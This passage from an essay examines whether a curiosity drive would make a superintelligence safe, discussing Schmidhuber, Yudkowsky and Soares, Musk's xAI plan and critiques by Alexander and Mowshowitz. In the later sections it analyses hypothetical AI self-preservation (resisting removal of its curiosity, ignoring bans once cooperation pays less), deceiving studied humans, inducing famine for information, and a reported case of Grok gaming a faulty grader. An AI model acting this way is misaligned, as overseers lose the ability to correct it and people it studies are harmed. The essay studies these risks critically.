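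Yudkowsky brought the wider argument to Schmidhuber's own field in 2011, in a conference volume that Schmidhuber and Looks helped to edit. His paper there, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, is a short version of *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. He writes that people who first hear about the problem of making a superintelligence safe often propose a simple design they think is enough. He thinks the problem can be solved, but not simply, and recommends that an AI learn human values in detail. A later article, *Complexity of value*, supports this with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake. According to the article, the items don't seem to reduce to one another and probably couldn't be encoded in a page of computer code. If the article is right, compression progress, which can be written in a single line, is too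 short a formula to stand in for the whole list, even if it captures curiosity well.

### A galaxy of cheesecakes

The latest version of the argument is in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) reply to people who think a superintelligence would have to be curious to learn what it needs. They agree that an AI with no interest in learning would do badly, but argue that joy in discovery is only one way to get the learning done, and that an AI could calculate the value of information instead.

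Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecakes and can't work out the best recipe in advance. It controls a billion galaxies. For its first million years it uses up one galaxy trying every plausible kind of cheesecake, never eating the same kind twice. When further improvements become negligibly small, it turns all the other galaxies into copies of the best cheesecake it has found. It knows that a human would find this boring, but it doesn't care. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that they don't expect any real AI to want this. The example is a vastly larger version of the two-lever problem. Because the agent has so much time and matter left, it explores more thoroughly than any human scientist could, yet exploring takes up only a billionth of its resources.

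They also argue that such an AI would have no reason to make itself curious. To the AI, a pill that made it delight in discovery would be like a pill that made people love opening car doors. People open car doors to get into cars, and someone who took that pill might stand there opening and closing the door without ever driving anywhere.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely explore through pure calculation, but they concede that language models may come to want some useful things for their own sake, as humans did. An AI that earned reward early in training for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about what is worth investigating. They are more confident that these instincts would not be much like human curiosity. This matters because developers train today's systems by rewarding behaviour and don't write their goals down. In 2009, one reader of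 *Value is Fragile* suggested that evolution might find it easier to produce a mind that explores forever than one that explores for a while and then stops. If the same is true of training, a lasting drive for novelty could appear without anyone intending it.

### When the calculation is out of reach

The designers of curious agents can fairly reply that nobody can carry out this calculation except in tiny examples. With ten levers that each pay out with some unknown probability, there are about $5 \times 10^{21}$ possible records of how often each lever has won and lost after 100 pulls, and a complete plan has to cover them all. A machine that handled ten trillion records a second would need more than 15 years to go through them once. If the levers are independent and the agent discounts the future at a steady rate, a mathematical shortcut lets it score each lever separately. But the shortcut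 fails when results from one lever give information about another, or when pulling a lever changes the world, and at least one of these is true of almost everything in real life.

A limited agent may also lack the estimates it needs to calculate the value of information, which depends on what the agent thinks it might find and how much that would be worth. An agent that has never earned a reward, like DQN in Montezuma's Revenge, can't estimate what might lie behind a door. Curiosity rewards gave other agents a reason to open the door anyway and raised their scores in that game, though not in every game. This is evidence for Schmidhuber's view that prewiring curiosity helps weak learners.

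Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent can calculate whether to investigate something odd without knowing what it might find. They discuss someone who notices an odd patch of ground, digs for no particular reason and finds buried treasure. No calculation seems able to recommend digging in such a case, but they answer that a mind can learn from many cases which kinds of oddity tend to be worth a closer look. If one odd patch in 500 hides something worth 1,000 coins, looking is worth 2 coins on average, so an agent should dig whenever digging costs less than that. Such an agent would always investigate a strange squawking noise in the bathroom, but would investigate a discoloured patch of ground only when this took little time or effort.

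They also doubt that human curiosity is a good guide to what is worth knowing. People long enjoyed the story that an angry Thor threw the lightning, while many students today are bored by the far more useful mathematics that explains it. A superintelligence could correct such biases much faster than evolution.

This answer works well for an agent that has a long record of surprises and can generalise from it. It doesn't help a new agent, which has to explore before it can learn that exploring is useful. A rule such as "look at odd things when looking takes little effort" is also a rule of thumb rather than an exact calculation. In that respect it is much like the drives that Schmidhuber wants to build in, except that the agent would drop it if it stopped being useful. The designers are therefore probably right about weak agents and the risk writers about very strong ones. However, a weak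 agent may become a strong one and keep a drive it no longer needs.

Designers can avoid some of these problems by using learning progress to choose an agent's goals without rewarding the agent for it. The language-model agent that picks its practice goals this way is close to what Yudkowsky recommended in 2001. Language models can also be told that exploring is useful, as his imaginary AI was, and they have already read this many times in their training data. The case for a built-in drive is strongest for agents that start with no knowledge, which are now less common.

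### Would an agent keep its curiosity?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that many agents able to rewrite their own code would remove a drive that had become a burden. An AI can get more of whatever else it wants by not wasting resources, so even one that starts with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation.

But their own argument against the happiness pill supports the opposite conclusion. They imagine an AI that wants only titanium cubes and could remake itself to pursue happiness. It correctly predicts that its future self would be happy and never want to change back, but it refuses because there would be fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that wants to learn for its own sake should refuse to become one that learns only when learning is useful, because it would then learn less. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is designed to judge changes to itself by its current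 goals in this way.

Whether an agent would keep its curiosity drive depends on whether curiosity is one of its goals or only one of its methods. Suppose an agent spends a tenth of its time on pure curiosity. With the drive, it expects 900 units of external reward and 200 of curiosity reward. Without the drive, it would expect 1,000 units of external reward, and what it learned along the way would be worth 50 units by its current curiosity reward. If the agent wants both rewards, it compares 1,100 with 1,050 and keeps the drive. If it wants only external reward, and curiosity is a habit that once helped it get that reward, it compares 900 with 1,000 and removes the habit. An agent of the first kind could still replace its ways of exploring with better ones, just as the paperclip maker would replace its ways of making paperclips.

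Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, because they expect the swap only if an AI has no preference for the emotional way of doing things. However, the reward formula doesn't determine which kind of agent a designer has made. Training that rewards curiosity can produce an agent that wants knowledge, one that wants something that correlated with knowledge during training, or one that explores out of habit. The published experiments can't distinguish these cases, because none of the agents could edit its own goals.

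Bostrom lists circumstances in which an agent might change even its final goals, and two of them bear on curiosity. First, an agent may delete part of its goal if storing and processing that part takes more resources than its likely effect on the agent's choices would justify. This could happen to a knowledge-seeking agent that has other goals and a finite amount to learn, because its curiosity would eventually affect almost none of its choices. Second, an agent may have a goal about its own goals, such as remaining an agent that is moved by compassion. A designer who wanted lasting curiosity could add a wish to stay curious, but this would also give the agent another reason to resist correction.

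### Curious by default, or safe because curious

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* begins with a hopeful argument that Yudkowsky and Soares have often heard. According to this argument, a superintelligence would inevitably value novelty and the creative spirit, so building one would go well. This involves two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that AI will value these things even if nobody plans it, and the second is that the outcome will be good if it does.

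The lever example and the cheesecakes are evidence against the prediction. They show that an agent can explore as much as it needs to without valuing novelty, so intelligence alone doesn't guarantee human-like curiosity. They don't rule out that training could produce it, and they aren't evidence against Schmidhuber's proposal, which was to build curiosity in on purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that an AI could in principle have any number of human qualities if its designers knew how to build them in.

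Whether a deliberately curious AI would be safe depends on its other goals and on what its reward measures. The encrypted-data objection concerns the reward. *Value is Fragile* adds a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on any particular formula. It describes two futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless. In one, a mind feels as if it is making discoveries but never makes any. In the other, a mind makes real discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy them, though he is unsure whether this is possible. Boredom is only one of the three qualities on his short list, and a drive for novelty does not supply the other two, sympathy and consciousness.

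Being curious only as a means does not make an AI safer. Such an AI stops exploring once exploration no longer serves its goal, but it keeps using resources. In the cheesecake example, the AI uses one galaxy for research and the other 999,999,999 for the routine that follows.

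## Would a curious superintelligence keep people around?

Schmidhuber and the entrepreneur Elon Musk both expect machines far more intelligent than people, and both think curiosity would make such machines less dangerous, but for almost opposite reasons. Musk hopes a curious machine would keep people around because it found them interesting, while Schmidhuber expects the machines to understand people, lose interest and go elsewhere.

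### Schmidhuber: protection through lack of interest

In the 2011 email interview *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber put the probability that badly made AI would wipe out humanity at "low for the next few months". Asked whether researchers should first work out how to make AI provably friendly, he replied that all attempts to ensure that only friendly AIs exist "seem doomed". He argued there, and again in his 2012 reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, that once someone publishes a workable recipe for self-improving AI that accepts any goal, many users will give it many different goals, some of which conflict with human ones. He expected physics and the supply of resources to then determine which AIs multiply, and the survivors to define in hindsight which values are good.

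This is an argument that nobody can guarantee every AI will be friendly, which leaves open whether someone could build a friendly one. It also depends on someone publishing the recipe, and one reader of the interview concluded that whoever finds the recipe should keep it secret.

The argument also fits poorly with Schmidhuber's expectation that future AIs will be curious scientists. Suppose two groups of AIs start out the same size. One grows by 10% a year, and the other grows by only 9% because it spends some of its resources on learning things that don't help it grow. After 500 years, the first group is almost 100 times as large as the second. If competition determines which goals survive, curiosity for its own sake will survive only if it also helps AIs multiply.

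In a later interview, The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), Schmidhuber predicts that AIs will be "super interested" in people until they understand life and civilisation. After that, they will care mostly about other AIs, as frogs care about other frogs, and will move into space, where there is far more sunlight. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he adds that people don't kill ants just because they are smarter than ants. In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says this gives people "some sort of protection through lack of interest", at least in the long run.

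His more recent statements emphasise the early fascination more. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber (2024) expects AI scientists to be very interested in how they emerged from human civilisation, though he also says that humans won't be able to follow them into space. According to the description of the interview *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (Machine Learning Street Talk, 2025), he goes further and argues that such AIs will want to protect life.

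An agent rewarded for compression progress loses interest in a subject as it masters it, because the reward for studying it falls to zero. This drive does not imply a wish to protect life. It gives the agent a reason to preserve what it studies while it is still learning, but that reason fades along with its interest.

Machines with no interest in people would have one less motive to harm them, but might also take less care to avoid harming them. Schmidhuber admits in the Hindu interview that humans have accidentally exterminated many species they didn't know existed. He argues that the machines will want resources that are mostly away from Earth, because the rest of the solar system, he says, gets two billion times as much solar energy. But the machines would start out on Earth. An industry that used a thousandth of Earth's sunlight and doubled every year would need all of it within ten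 years, so people would be safe only if it moved into space well before then.

### Musk: protection through interest

Musk presented his plan in July 2023, when he introduced his AI company, xAI, in a live audio talk on Twitter. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* (Shin, 2023) reports that he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and truth-seeking, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He thought all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting than humanity. He preferred making an AI curious and truth-seeking to programming morality into it, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI that had learned a definition of good could easily flip to the opposite.

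Musk later named truth, beauty and curiosity as the most important things for an AI, according to Singju Post's transcript of a November 2025 interview with the investor Nikhil Kamath. He says that believing falsehoods could drive an AI insane, and that a curious AI would rather watch humanity continue than exterminate it. He finds beauty harder to describe. Quotewise, a collection of quotations, has an undated version in which he says an AI that cares about all three "will care about us".

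Musk gave his fullest defence of this idea in February 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that xAI's mission, to understand the universe, requires an AI to be curious and to exist. He argued that such an AI would therefore want intelligence to spread and last, and to see what becomes of humanity. Patel objected that humans also try to understand the universe but aren't helping chimpanzees to expand. Musk answered that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them instead.

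Musk told Patel that it would be foolish to expect people to control machines with a million times more intelligence than all biological life. He repeated the reserve comparison and the doubt about control in October 2026, in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson that the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) published as *Musk on Superintelligence and Embodied Intelligence*. He also leaves open that the plan could fail. In Hetzner (2025), *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, he says AI will most likely be good for people, but that he would want to be around to see it even if it weren't.

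### Would people stay interesting?

Musk's argument needs four premises:

1. A curious machine would find people interesting.
2. It would continue to find them interesting.
3. It would learn most from people who are alive and free.
4. Nothing else it could do with the same resources would teach it more.

Three days after the Twitter talk, the blogger Scott Alexander replied on his site Astral Codex Ten with *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He argues that the goal of understanding the universe can't be the whole safety plan, though he thinks it would be an admirable goal for an AI and likes Musk's wish to avoid imposing one group's morality on everyone.

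The first premise is the easiest to accept. People are full of patterns that a machine could learn, and Schmidhuber expects it to be fascinated by them at first. But it might not be interested in the things people value in themselves. Alexander imagines that fingerprints are our most complex feature and that eating is simple to explain. In that case, the machine might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge.

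The second premise is much weaker, and Schmidhuber's theory is evidence against it. Suppose the machine could get 50 units of curiosity reward a year by using people's resources for something else. The table shows how long studying people would give it more reward than that if the reward for studying them fell by a fixed percentage each year.

| Starting reward per year | Yearly fall | Years until it drops below 50 |
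|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 28 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 298 |

Making people ten times as interesting at the start adds only 22 years. How quickly the machine comes to understand them matters far more, and a superintelligence would presumably learn fast.

Once an agent rewarded for compression progress understands how people live, it earns little from the new things they do every day, because most of them either fit patterns it already knows or happen by chance. To keep rewarding it, people would have to keep creating new patterns, as they do when they invent a language or a branch of mathematics. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that every discovery about living things uncovers new puzzles, which gives some support to the idea that people could remain interesting to the agent. Even so, people would have to create new patterns faster than a far more intelligent machine could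 learn them.

Musk thinks people may be living in a simulation, and he told Patel that whoever runs it would end it if it became boring, as people do with their own simulations. A curious machine could treat humanity the same way if people stopped being interesting.

### Alive and free?

Alexander answers the third premise briefly: many scientists are curious about fruit flies, which "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". He notes that scientists have built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, but that once the scientists had learned what they wanted to know, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats swim before they drown. A curious machine might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer for comparison.

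A machine rewarded for information gain can benefit from cruelty. Suppose it has two equally likely theories about how people share food. Under both, 95% of people share when there is plenty. In a famine, 90% share under one theory and 10% under the other. The machine learns nothing about which theory is right by watching someone in times of plenty, but it gains an average of 0.53 bits by watching someone in a famine. It therefore has a reason to cause a famine if none occurs.

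Musk's companies look for data in a similar way, though without hurting anyone. He told Kamath that Tesla already has plenty of data on straight roads in sunshine, so it looks for bad weather and near head-on collisions in its driving simulations. Schmidhuber gives another example in the Hindu interview: parents let children explore the world but punish them for burning ants with a lens. The children's curiosity didn't stop them from harming the ants, so the parents had to add an external reward.

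The best defence of the premise is that interference can spoil what the machine wants to study. Captives behave differently from free people, and nobody can rerun the only known civilisation after destroying it. A patient machine that expected to have better instruments later would therefore have a reason to leave at least some people undisturbed. This is a serious argument against extermination, but the machine wouldn't need to keep everyone. A random sample of 10,000 people is usually enough to measure how common a trait is to within one percentage point. Studying large societies would take more people than that, but perhaps not eight billion. The machine could also run Alexander's experiment on some people and leave others free as a control group.

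Musk's example of chimpanzee reserves supports this reading better than the hopeful one. People do protect some chimpanzees and study them in the wild, but they have also experimented on captive ones and cleared much of the forest where the species lived.

### Better than every substitute?

When Patel asked whether people were really the most interesting arrangement of atoms, Musk answered that they were more interesting than rocks. Patel pointed out that the machine could turn people's atoms into something else, such as robots. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would provide only a few more robots, all identical, and the machine would lose everything it could have learned from people.

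Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026) that the robots needn't be identical, since a machine that wanted variety could make each one different. The fourth premise requires people to be more interesting than the best alternative, so comparing them with rocks, one of the worst, doesn't establish it. Alexander suggests intelligent lizard-people as an alternative, which the machine might find more attractive after studying humans for a thousand years. He thinks the machine would most likely scan everyone, destroy the originals and run simulations, many of them crude. Another alternative for an agent rewarded for compression progress is the encryption device from the 2009 exchange, which needs no people.

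Musk's point about quantity is still his best argument. If learning grows in proportion to energy, a machine that learned a trillion bits per second from the rest of the solar system would gain only about 500 more bits per second by taking Earth's sunlight. People would be worth keeping as long as they taught it more than that, which would be very easy for a whole civilisation.

But even this low threshold may not protect people for long. If they taught the machine a billion bits per second at first and the rate fell by 10% a year, it would drop below 500 after about 138 years. Their survival would then depend on the machine having no use for the planet, as Schmidhuber hopes. The argument also doesn't apply to the early years, before the machine can draw on the rest of the solar system.

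Musk sometimes adds a direct concern for people. He told Patel that he would remind Grok, xAI's AI model, to expand human consciousness. That might work, but this second goal would then be protecting people, rather than curiosity. Someone would also have to specify what is good for people, which is the problem Musk wanted to avoid by relying on curiosity.

### Has anyone built it?

Alexander's other main objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI this particular drive. Suppose a developer rewards an AI whenever its behavior looks curious. The AI discovers Mayan cities in the jungle and sends probes to the moons of Neptune, so it passes every test. But it could have learned to want knowledge of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it might empty the solar system so that there was nothing left to learn about it. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Musk's wish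 to see where humanity goes, since that is easiest to find out if humanity goes nowhere.

This danger depends on whether the AI values knowing or learning. If it knows 90 facts out of 100 and values the proportion it knows, it can reach 100% by destroying what the other ten are about. An agent rewarded for learning progress would gain nothing by destroying those things and would lose the chance to study them. Schmidhuber's kind of reward therefore avoids the empty solar system, but an agent with this reward also gradually loses interest in people. A designer who wanted to keep people safe through curiosity alone would have to avoid both problems.

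Musk's accounts of xAI's work don't describe either kind of reward. When Patel asked about xAI's technical approach, Musk talked about debugging tools that would trace an AI's mistakes to their source, down to single neurons if necessary. He also expects future training to test an AI's inventions and theories against physics. A reward for theories that pass experimental tests would come closest to a curiosity reward, but the AI would receive it for being right, whether or not it had learned anything new.

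The training he has described is more ordinary, with Grok earning reward from an external grader. *Musk: AI is being forced to answer questions at gunpoint*, an article on the Chinese site ifeng (2026), reports him saying that during reinforcement learning the grading program sometimes marked correct answers as wrong, and the model then searched for whatever answer would pass. Such training rewards Grok for satisfying the grader, even at the expense of the truth, which Musk ranks first.

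Mowshowitz also relays press reports from February 2026 that xAI's safety staff had left. Musk replied that safety was everyone's job at the company. The departures matter because a plan like this depends on someone checking what goals the AI has learned, but they don't show whether curiosity would work.

### Telling it to stop

Alexander also asks what happens if the plan goes wrong. Musk could order an obedient AI to be as curious as possible, then tell it to stop if it began to dissect people. He would have no such control over an AI that was only curious. The obedient AI would lose nothing it cares about by stopping, because its curiosity is a means of carrying out an order, whereas the purely curious AI would give up everything it could have learned by continuing.

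However, a purely curious agent would accept some corrections. It would probably welcome Musk's debugging tools when they fixed errors in its world model, because it would then learn faster. It might also accept a ban on dissection while it needed people's help. If dissection were worth 100 units of learning and voluntary cooperation 300, it would learn more by obeying the ban, but once it had good simulations and cooperation was worth only 20, it would learn more by ignoring it. Like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, it would have the strongest reason to resist attempts to remove its curiosity.

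A drive to find the truth would not make the machine honest either. Patel pointed out that an AI could lie to people while being right about physics. Psychologists sometimes hide the purpose of an experiment from participants because knowing it would change how they behave. A machine that studied people would have the same reason to deceive them.

Obedience also has problems, and the first is deciding whom the AI should obey. Schmidhuber argues in his 2024 talk that people can't prevent the misuse of AI because there is no "us", only eight billion people with different opinions, some of them at war with each other. He also thinks that AIs that can't set their own goals won't become as smart as those that can. If so, curious AIs might outcompete obedient ones. The experiments so far support only the weaker claim that curiosity can help an agent learn when external reward is rare.

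Alexander expects a world of obedient AIs to look somewhat like today's, with many people and governments pursuing different aims. He thinks this is safer than choosing one goal now for the whole future. He also sees a practical advantage in obedience, because developers can test it on weak AIs that do office work and fix problems before AIs become powerful. They could later ask a slightly superhuman AI to help make its successors safe, whereas a purely curious AI might prefer to study insects.

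If Musk is right that people can't control a superintelligence, an order to stop would eventually fail even with an obedient AI. That is a reason to choose its initial goal more carefully, because nobody could reverse the choice. Alexander notes that Musk would still be deciding for everyone, but irrevocably. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk writer Rob Bensinger, who rejects the assumption that people must build such a machine and hope it wants them around, since they could instead agree on an international ban on developing superintelligence.
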